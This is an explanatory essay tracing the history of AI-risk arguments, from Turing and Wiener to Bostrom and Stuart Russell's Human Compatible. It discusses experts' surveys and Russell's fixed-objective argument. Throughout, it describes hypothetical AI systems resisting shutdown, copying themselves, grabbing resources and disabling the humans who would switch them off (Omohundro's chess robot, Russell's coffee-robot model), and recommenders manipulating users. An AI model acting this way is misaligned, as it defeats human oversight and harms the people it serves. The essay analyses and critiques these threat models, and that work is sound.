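# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible and Reith Lectures: a mainstream scientist's case for AI risk

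## Background: who argued for AI risk before Russell, and how they were heard

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook in the field. He is also one of the best-known scientists to argue that the field, if it succeeds on its present course, could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. He made that case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) and to radio listeners in the 2021 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series. Others had made much the same argument before him, some of them decades earlier, and much of their audience took it for science fiction. Did Russell change that, and if so, how much of the change was due to him?

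*AI risk* here means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and causes catastrophe, up to human extinction. It excludes biased hiring software, job losses and other harms that the phrase often covers elsewhere. *General-purpose AI* is Russell's term for a system that can learn to do well at the full range of tasks humans can do. A *superintelligence* would be a machine far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour serve what people want. An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. For example, a machine that balances a power grid and a machine that proves theorems have different purposes, but neither can do its job if somebody unplugs it, so staying switched on is useful to both. The worry is that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have good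 reason to stay on and gather resources, and people would then be unable to correct it.

### Warnings from inside computing

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, twice raised the possibility that machines might surpass people on BBC radio, seventy years before Russell's lectures. In a talk of May 1951, he said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if its makers kept it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. He put the danger within the next thousand years, "remote but not astronomically remote". He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC Home Service discussion programme *The '51 Society*. There he supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and concluded that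 at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, called the passage "comic-strip stuff", while others have read it as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who assumed their own work was safe. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson certainly took him seriously. Jefferson had attacked the notion of thinking machines in a public lecture in 1949, but it was the idea's effect on politics and religion that alarmed him. Turing did not explain why machines would come to take control, or what anyone might do about it.

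Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which *Science* printed from a lecture he had given the previous December, began with programs that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that when a machine improves its own policy, its designer loses track of how it reaches its conclusions. He also concluded that because the machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late that they should switch it off.

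Wiener gave examples of machines that do exactly what they were told. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. A bottle factory running for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games, under rules that did not match what the country wanted, could pursue a win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was describing the alignment problem in a leading scientific journal more than half a century before *Human Compatible*.

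Wiener did not get a respectful hearing everywhere. He complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" on the ground that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. The introduction to a press interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, began with the question of whether computers with humanlike brains were "just science fiction".

The third of these early figures, the statistician I. J. Good, had worked beside Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". The important thing, he said, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

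The better-known version of the argument, Good (1965), is more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first such machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to the documentary maker James Barrat, people who quote the passage usually drop that condition. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever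 invent*, Barrat also reports that Good came to doubt his opening line. In an unpublished biographical note of 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat, who got the note from Good's assistant, is the only source for this story.

Turing spoke on the national broadcaster, Wiener wrote in *Science* from a chair at MIT, and Good was a wartime codebreaker whom IBM invited to lecture. If eminent credentials were enough to make AI risk respectable, it would have been respectable by 1965. Machines could do very little then, which is an obvious difference from Russell's time, but this cannot fully explain the reception, since a poll from the early 1970s suggests that specialists were divided. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the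 British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half thought it negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

The idea survived partly in fiction. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, revived Good's argument in an essay on the "singularity", his name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He suggested that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel its effects. From about 2000 a small number of people began to treat the idea as a research problem again, and their standing was very different from Wiener's.

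Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. He founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and worked on what he called "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would remain safe for people as it changed. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning, science and AI for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and in 2009 he started his own site, LessWrong. The community that formed around Yudkowsky, LessWrong and MIRI is usually known as the rationalists. They had no university department and mostly published outside the journals, but Oxford University Press printed two chapters by Yudkowsky in a 2008 volume on global catastrophes, and Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed one of them.

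The rationalists knew that their warnings sounded like science fiction. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. It warned instead that an AI indifferent to people might take the scarce resources they need to live and use them for something else.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote under the name of his own venture, Self-Aware Systems, stated the argument most plainly. In a paper on what he called the basic AI drives, Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because they follow from the goal of playing good chess. The robot can't play while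 it is off, so if it reasons well about its goal, it will try to stay on. It will also seek more copies and more computing power, because they mean more and better chess. These are instrumental goals, and the example shows that they can be dangerous even when the final goal is harmless.

Omohundro presented the paper in 2008 at the first conference on "artificial general intelligence". A minority of the field used that label because they wanted to pursue human-level AI directly while most researchers worked on narrower problems, so the venue was somewhat outside the mainstream. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had expected listeners to agree that there was a problem and start looking for safe designs. But recordings of some of his early lectures show people standing, red-faced and shouting.

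Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, made a calmer objection. It argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its designers gave it to search. "Prevent the humans from unplugging me" is not a chess move. More computing power will only make the program search further among chess moves, and it makes no sense to talk of the program stepping outside them. This seems right about ordinary chess programs and is a fair complaint about the example, but it does much less to weaken Omohundro's general claim. A system that plans actions in the physical world already has switches, people and other computers within its search space, and a general-purpose AI would have to be a system of that kind. The remaining disagreement is therefore over whether anyone will build such a system and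 whether it would pursue goals as single-mindedly as Omohundro assumed.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had the strongest institutional position of the three. He had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 with money from the technology millionaire James Martin. Yet he too came from outside mainstream academia. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile for the *New Yorker*, traced his ideas to the transhumanists, who hoped to overcome disease and death through technology and did much of their arguing in an internet discussion group in the 1990s. Bostrom joined the group in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. Khatchadourian judged that his achievement was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought. His Oxford post made those ideas easier to take seriously, but he was still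 a philosopher and did not build the technology he made claims about.

### What experts said in 2012 and 2013

While Bostrom was writing his book on the subject, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed specialists on what they believed. They did so, they wrote, because some quarters were worried about superintelligence while in others "these issues are ignored or considered science fiction". They sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

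To avoid loaded terms, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. Assuming it would eventually exist, they then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival. They also divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

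| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
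| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Across all respondents, the median date for a 90 percent chance was 2075. The 13 percent for "on balance bad" and the 18 percent for "extremely bad" add up to 31 percent, which Müller and Bostrom summarized as about a one in three chance of a bad or worse outcome.

That headline number needs care because more than two fifths of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences, which drew people who thought the goal worth pursuing now. Among the 100 most-cited authors, the nearest thing in the poll to the field's establishment, the two bad outcomes together came to 21 percent, but 71 of the 100 did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to take part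 because he considered the questionnaire biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence "misguided". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to settle whether most non-respondents agreed with Dreyfus.

Still, 8 percent is a striking average for the probability of existential catastrophe, coming from some of the most-cited people in AI. It may overstate how widely they shared the worry, since a few high answers among the 29 could produce that average even if many answered zero. But at least some senior researchers treated the danger as a real possibility when asked privately for a probability, though few of them were saying so in public.

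### *Superintelligence* and its reception

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), the topic had until then mostly been confined to conference papers such as Omohundro's, wide-ranging edited collections and journalistic books. Bostrom built his case on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is logically possible for a mind as able as Einstein's to want only to count blades of grass. The second, instrumental convergence, is a general form of Omohundro's point. It holds that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals, including self-preservation, protecting one's present goals from change, and acquiring resources. If both claims are true, intelligence does not bring good intentions with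 it, and a very capable system with carelessly chosen goals will by default come into conflict with people. Bostrom also used Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that a single project might get so far ahead of the others that nobody could stop it.

The intelligence explosion was the part that informed readers doubted most. Brundage, who admired the book, set out several objections. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, which can't all be improved in one place, so a lone project could hardly outpace the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology, an assumption behind Bostrom's account of a sudden take-off. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines as it perhaps limits human minds. These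 objections concern how fast and how far AI could advance, and mostly don't address the two basic claims. Brundage thought the book had demolished the assumption that people could go on ignoring the subject.

*Superintelligence* also became a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk told his followers that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended the book. Stephen Hawking echoed its warning, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. AI researchers were much less receptive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he did not worry about AI risk for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the whole debate was really about religion. By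 late 2015 an Oxford institute and several billionaires were behind the warning, but Khatchadourian noted that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to be the ones who worked on it.

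## How the textbook author came to warn about his own field

Russell was an exception to Khatchadourian's remark that people who worked on AI tended not to worry about it. When *Superintelligence* came out, he had been doing AI research for about thirty years, and much of the field had learned or taught the subject from his textbook. Born in Portsmouth in 1962, he studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986.

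### Research, teaching and honours

Russell's early research was about how machines should make decisions. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that his doctoral work in the 1980s led him to think the field's definition of rational behaviour was impossible to meet. A perfectly rational agent would have to consider every possible sequence of actions across the entire future, and no computer can do that. He turned to *bounded rationality*, the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power ought to decide, for example by looking a few steps ahead and guessing the rest. This work did not concern extinction, but in it he had already argued once, on technical grounds, that AI researchers had defined their goal badly.

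A second line of work mattered more for his later argument. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine watches somebody behave and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. If a driver slows down near a school, the machine might infer that the driver cares about more than arriving early. Russell named the problem in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000, well over a decade before he began warning the public about AI. The Royal Society, in *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, also credits him with work on uniting probability and logic, and with a new monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

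Most people in computing knew Russell for the textbook. The Royal Society says the book is used at over 1,500 universities in 135 countries. TIME's short profile, *Stuart Russell*, gives 1,547 institutions in 134 countries and cites the book's website. But both figures count adoptions, and a lecturer can adopt an AI textbook for its chapters on search and probability without assigning the one about the future of the field.

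Short biographies usually list his honours together, which makes it easy to credit *Human Compatible* with prestige that he did not yet have. Dates sort this out:

| Year | Honour | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Computers and Thought Award (shared), the leading international prize for AI researchers under 35 | Before the book |
| 1997 | Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Before the book |
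| 2003 | Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Before the book |
| 2005 | ACM Karlstrom Outstanding Educator Award | Before the book |
| 2011 | Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science | Before the book |
| 2012 | Blaise Pascal Chair in Paris, held until 2014 | Before the book |
| June 2021 | OBE, for services to AI research | Between the book and the lectures |
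| 2022 | Research Excellence award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) | After both |
| 2025 | Fellow of the Royal Society; member of the US National Academy of Engineering | After both |

When Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, he had a chair, a textbook and a solid set of honours from his own profession, all for research or teaching. His more prestigious British and American honours came later. They can't explain why people listened to him in 2019, but they suggest that his colleagues still respected him after years of public warnings. Only one person before him had won both of IJCAI's main research awards.

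### Risk in the textbook

Russell and Norvig raised the subject in the final chapter of the first edition, in 1995, in a section headed "What if we do succeed?" It was an unusual question for a textbook when most of the field was still trying to build systems that worked. Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* that they pointed to good and bad possibilities but came to no firm conclusion. Later in the decade, he put the question to colleagues at a workshop called "The Big Picture". He came away with the impression that most of them were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by a charity evaluator then looking into AI.

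The treatment was much more specific in the third edition, published in 2010. Russell and Norvig listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI, along with lost jobs and too much leisure. They discussed Omohundro's work and gave a paragraph to Yudkowsky's friendly AI. That paragraph is more guarded than later accounts suggest. They wrote that Yudkowsky "asserts" that a desire not to harm humans should be part of the design from the start, and that designers should expect both flaws in their designs and changes in the machine as it learns. In their own voice, they concluded that the challenge was to set up checks and balances for evolving systems and to give them "utility functions that will remain friendly in the face of such changes". (A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are.) So they accepted that this was a real design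 problem, but they did not say how likely or how urgent it was, and they left the opening chapter's definition of AI unchanged.

They changed the definition in the fourth edition, in 2020. In the preface they explained that earlier editions had defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with people supplying the objective. They no longer assumed that the machine has a fixed objective and knows what it is. It may be unsure what the people it works for really want, and it has to act sensibly while it finds out. Most of the book's algorithms still start from a given objective, because those are the algorithms the field has, but the revision moved Russell's concern from the back of the standard textbook to the front. He had already presented the idea to the general public a year earlier, in *Human Compatible*. In February 2020 he gave a talk called "How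 Not to Destroy the World with AI" at the AAAI conference in New York, according to Carnegie Council (2020), which interviewed him there.

### From conference panel to newspaper, 2013–14

Russell had left the question open in 1995. He recalled in *Human Compatible* that by the time of his textbook's third edition, the people worried about superhuman AI had mostly been outsiders. In 2013 he became convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried the argument out on an audience of mostly retired nonscientists at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London.

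That recollection comes from six years later, but slides from the time support it. Russell began *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel at the 2013 IJCAI conference, one of the field's main meetings, with what everyone in the room took for granted. They wanted to build intelligent systems, and the more intelligent the better. Progress was speeding up, and an industrial and military race had begun. He then quoted Good's line about the last invention, leaving out the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote on one slide that success would be "the biggest event in human history", and on the next he added "and perhaps the last event in human history". The panel included a recent president of the AAAI, a developer of Google's driverless car, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to TIME, an email from Human Rights Watch that same year led Russell to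 campaign against autonomous weapons.

GiveWell's notes from the following February record the obstacles Russell saw. For years, the danger had been left to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community "usually lacking strong technical credentials". An AAAI panel a few years earlier had mainly concluded that the technology was too distant to worry about. Researchers also tended to take talk of risk as technophobia and an attack on their field. Russell thought they had misjudged their own interests. He expected advanced AI to bring enormous benefits, but thought that reckless deployment would forfeit all of them, because society would tolerate such a technology, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe. He was addressing colleagues who wanted AI to succeed, and an outsider could not have made this argument to them as easily.

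His first warning to a mass audience came in April 2014, when the *Huffington Post* published an article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. *The Independent* ran a version on 1 May. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of a Johnny Depp film to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". The best-known sentences, which say that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, are close to the slides from the year before and so probably came from Russell. The blogger Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, picked out another passage, which Russell used again in *Human Compatible*. In it, the four men ask whether, if a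 superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell it to call when it got here.

Of the four, only Russell worked on AI, but for a while at least, Hawking's fame counted for more with the public than Russell's expertise. The public associated the article with Hawking, whose name *The Independent* put in the headline. When Lanier attacked the whole idea that November, he complained about two "respected figures", Hawking and Elon Musk, and did not mention Russell.

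### The reply on Edge.org

Russell made the clearest short statement of his case in response to an attack by Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk for the online salon Edge.org, Lanier (2014) accepted that the algorithms were useful but called the story around them a new religion. He argued that this story hid the work of the people whose data made the systems run, and distracted everyone from the real danger. His example was somebody learning to print cheap assassination drones. He said it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world, does the harm, so policy should target it.

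Edge.org invited other thinkers to comment, and Russell began his comment with a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell admitted that this proved nothing about AI. The story shows only that something an eminent expert calls impossible can look possible a day later, and presumably most such verdicts hold up for longer. Russell said he needed only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", which is a low standard. His case therefore depends mostly on the argument that followed.

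AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reprints the core of his argument, and the same group later asked AI researchers about the passage in its surveys. Russell wrote that the concern "is not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions whose outcomes score well on a utility function, which presumably comes from a human designer. He saw two problems: the function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to stay on and acquire resources because both help it achieve its goals.

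He then gave a mathematical reason for expecting a small mismatch to do great damage. A system that chooses values for *n* variables to maximise an objective that depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, will often push the remaining *n − k* variables to extreme values. For example, a haulage firm's computer might set both its drivers' hours on the road and their hours of sleep, with an objective that counts only deliveries. Every hour of sleep converted into driving adds deliveries, so the timetable that scores best allows as little sleep as possible. As Russell put it, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He said "often" because some omitted variables have no such trade-off with the ones that count, and the system gains nothing by changing them and may well leave them alone. But trade-offs of this kind are common, because time, money, energy and land all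 have competing uses.

Russell did not name Lanier, but he had an answer to the point about actuators. He wrote that a very capable decision maker connected to the internet would already have billions of screens and most of our infrastructure within its reach. There would then be no single device to regulate. Lanier could fairly have replied that no such decision maker existed in 2014, and that he was talking about harms people were already suffering.

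Russell proposed on Edge.org that AI researchers change their goal and aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". They should treat this as part of AI itself, he argued, much as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. No one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, he wrote, and such regulation seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected", though in 2023 he signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published within days of the conversation, opened with the complaint that some contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Russell agreed that these contributors were answering weak arguments, but his own case began from what AI researchers were already paid to do, and a reader could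 follow it without having read Bostrom.

### The 2015 open letter and the founding of CHAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Russell signed it, as did Norvig, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories emphasized the potential benefits, including the eradication of disease and poverty, and asked for more research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". Neither extinction nor superintelligence appears in the letter, although an attached research agenda covered topics from driverless cars and jobs to the control of very capable systems. The mild wording made the letter easy to sign, so a signature is poor evidence that somebody shared Russell's view of the danger. Still, the letter presented AI safety as ordinary technical work, endorsed by people who built AI.

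Funding soon followed through the institute's grant programme, for which Musk supplied most of the money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, gives the recommended award to Russell as $342,727. The project aimed to give AI systems something like people's ability to infer what others want and use that to help them.

In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley with colleagues from Berkeley and other universities, including Cornell and Michigan. Its aim, according to CHAI (2022), is to "reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems" that people can still control when the systems match or exceed human decision-making. By 2022 it had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

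Most of CHAI's initial funding, $5,555,550 over five years, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project. The Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute gave smaller grants, and Open Philanthropy later recommended more than $12 million in further grants. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, whose staff had interviewed Russell in 2014. Russell had told GiveWell that support from the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon's research agency was "conceivable but unlikely" until researchers had a technical framework to work in. CHAI's founding at a leading public university is good evidence that established computer scientists would work on the problem. But because the center depended mainly on donors who already took the danger seriously, its founding is only weak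 evidence that the usual funders of computer science had been persuaded.

### How independent was he?

Russell was already on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge by February 2014, before his first article for the public. Hawking and Tegmark were on it too (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). In the article, Russell and his three co-authors named the Cambridge centre as one of a few small institutes doing serious research on the subject, along with the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which Russell also advised. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to MIRI, had helped set up both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. The author note in *The Independent* mentioned Russell's chair and his textbook but not his place on the Cambridge board.

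The funders belonged to the same circle. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists strategy conversations with MIRI in 2013 and 2014 alongside the interview with Russell. Russell, the institutes and their donors are therefore not fully independent sources on the danger, since their views draw partly on the same conversations.

Russell was already asking what success in AI would mean in 1995, when Yudkowsky was a teenager and MIRI did not exist. He came to the question on his own, but much of his answer came from others, and he was open about that. He and Norvig cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro in 2010, and GiveWell's notes refer to Bostrom's example of a machine that pursues paperclips at any cost. On Edge.org, Russell sent readers to "the more substantial arguments proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". He described two problems there. Wiener had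 stated the first in 1960, and Omohundro the second in 2008.

Russell's testimony is therefore valuable as a review of the argument by someone who did not invent it. He knew how AI systems work, had reason to protect the field's reputation after thirty years in it, and was well placed to find any obvious mistake. Other specialists with the same training read the argument and rejected it, so his verdict can't settle the matter. But critics could no longer say that only people who had never built an AI system believed it. His remedy drew much less on the earlier advocates than his warning did, since it grew out of the work on inverse reinforcement learning that he had begun in 1998.

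## The argument of Human Compatible: why a fixed objective is dangerous

Russell gave his warning in a few paragraphs on Edge.org in 2014 and expanded it into a book, *Human Compatible*, five years later. He wrote the book for the general public but also hoped to persuade AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". Three of its ten chapters deal with what could go wrong. They centre on what he called the problem of control, which is how people can keep "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us".

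### From a fixed objective to loss of control

Russell made his case in prose, with many examples along the way, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI researchers build machines that optimise a fixed objective, and people supply the objective.
2. People cannot state what they want completely and correctly.
3. The more capable a machine is, the more damage it does when it pursues a wrong objective.
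4. A capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it.

Therefore, if the field makes machines more capable than people and keeps giving them fixed objectives, people will lose control of them.

The conclusion depends on the field succeeding, and Russell was cautious about when that would happen. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he told Pinker, a psychologist, that he expected superintelligent AI later than most experts did and was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century.

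Russell calls the method in the first premise the *standard model*. He traces it to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means, not ends, and that a doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Bernoulli and others later added probability and utility, but they too took the goals as given. AI researchers adopted the same idea when they defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. A route planner receives a destination and a cost for each mile, a reinforcement learner receives a reward, and each looks for the behaviour that scores best. Control engineers similarly minimise a cost function and statisticians a loss function, and neither discipline teaches students much about where the function should come from.

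Russell thought this a reasonable account of intelligence in people, who have objectives of their own. Machines do not, so "we give them objectives", as he wrote in an October 2019 *New York Times* op-ed excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), and a more intelligent machine is more likely to complete the one it has. Any mistake in the objective therefore directly affects the machine's behaviour.

King Midas is Russell's example of such a mistake. In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He gets his wish, and his food, his drink and (in some versions) his daughter turn to gold. Midas did want gold, but he left out the other things he wanted, which he had no reason to mention until he lost them. He could have made exceptions for his food, family, clothes and bed, but he would have had to think of each one beforehand.

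Russell believes that more careful thought will not complete a list of human values, because people only think to mention things that somebody might change. He pointed out to Pinker that no such list includes the colour of the sky. Nobody argues about it because nobody can change it at present, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He guessed that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still lack a million that ought to be there.

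Russell's ocean example shows how a faulty objective becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. People ask a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a catalyst that does so very quickly. But the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. A weaker system given the same instruction might have recommended adding crushed limestone to the water, and the gap in its objective would have done little harm. The stronger system has the same faulty objective, but it can find actions that nobody had thought to rule out. Oxygen is an example of the omitted variables in the mathematical point Russell had made on Edge.org. If using up oxygen improves the score even slightly, an optimiser will keep using it.

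An obvious objection is that a more capable machine should also be better at working out what people meant. Russell answers that under the standard model this understanding does not change what the machine does, because its objective gives it no reason to act on what they meant. Several of his critics reject this claim.

The fourth premise is Omohundro's claim about self-preservation, which Russell illustrated with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He stated it more exactly in a 2019 argument on Facebook, which a member of LessWrong preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example was a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions one after another, moves between states with known probabilities, and collects rewards. The robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the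 coffee and nothing for anything else. A person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, so if it simply sets out, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can first press a button that disables the person, without any penalty, it is certain to deliver the coffee and its expected reward is 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small. Russell stressed that the model contained "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

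The calculation is correct. It shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people even if nobody gave it a wish to live or to dominate. It doesn't show how often real tasks have the same structure, since Russell chose the rewards and attached no penalty to using the button.

### Social media as a real case

Russell's main real-life example was the software that decides what social media users see. Its objective, in his account, was to maximise click-through, the rate at which people click on what it shows them. It can do this by learning what each person likes, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. The software need not understand any of this, and he told Pinker that such algorithms "don't know that human beings exist at all". If each item shifts a user's tastes a little,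 and the software learns from the clicks that follow, it can discover by trial and error which sequences of items lead to more clicks later.

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave a similar example in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021). A machine told to sell more fertility treatment might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them would need it, which may be easier than finding new customers.

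Russell sometimes stated the social media claim as fact. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 magazine article based on a chapter of the book, he wrote that the algorithms learn to manipulate human preferences, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". He later wrote, more cautiously, that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. The claim has three parts, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

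Companies did give a poor objective to a system used by billions. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in the 2019 exchange that Facebook had stopped maximising click-through several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He meant this as reassurance. Russell replied that Facebook must have stopped because the objective was wrong, and that LeCun had just said people would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a very powerful machine. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared. Both descriptions fit what happened. The mistake supports Russell's second premise, but the correction counts equally against his conclusion.

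There is much less evidence that the software learned to change its users. A system that only predicts the next click isn't rewarded for changing the person who clicks. A system that plans for clicks over weeks or months could be, but outsiders mostly can't tell which systems do this. Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, showed in 2022 that recommenders trained for long-term engagement can learn to shift their users' preferences, but the users were simulated.

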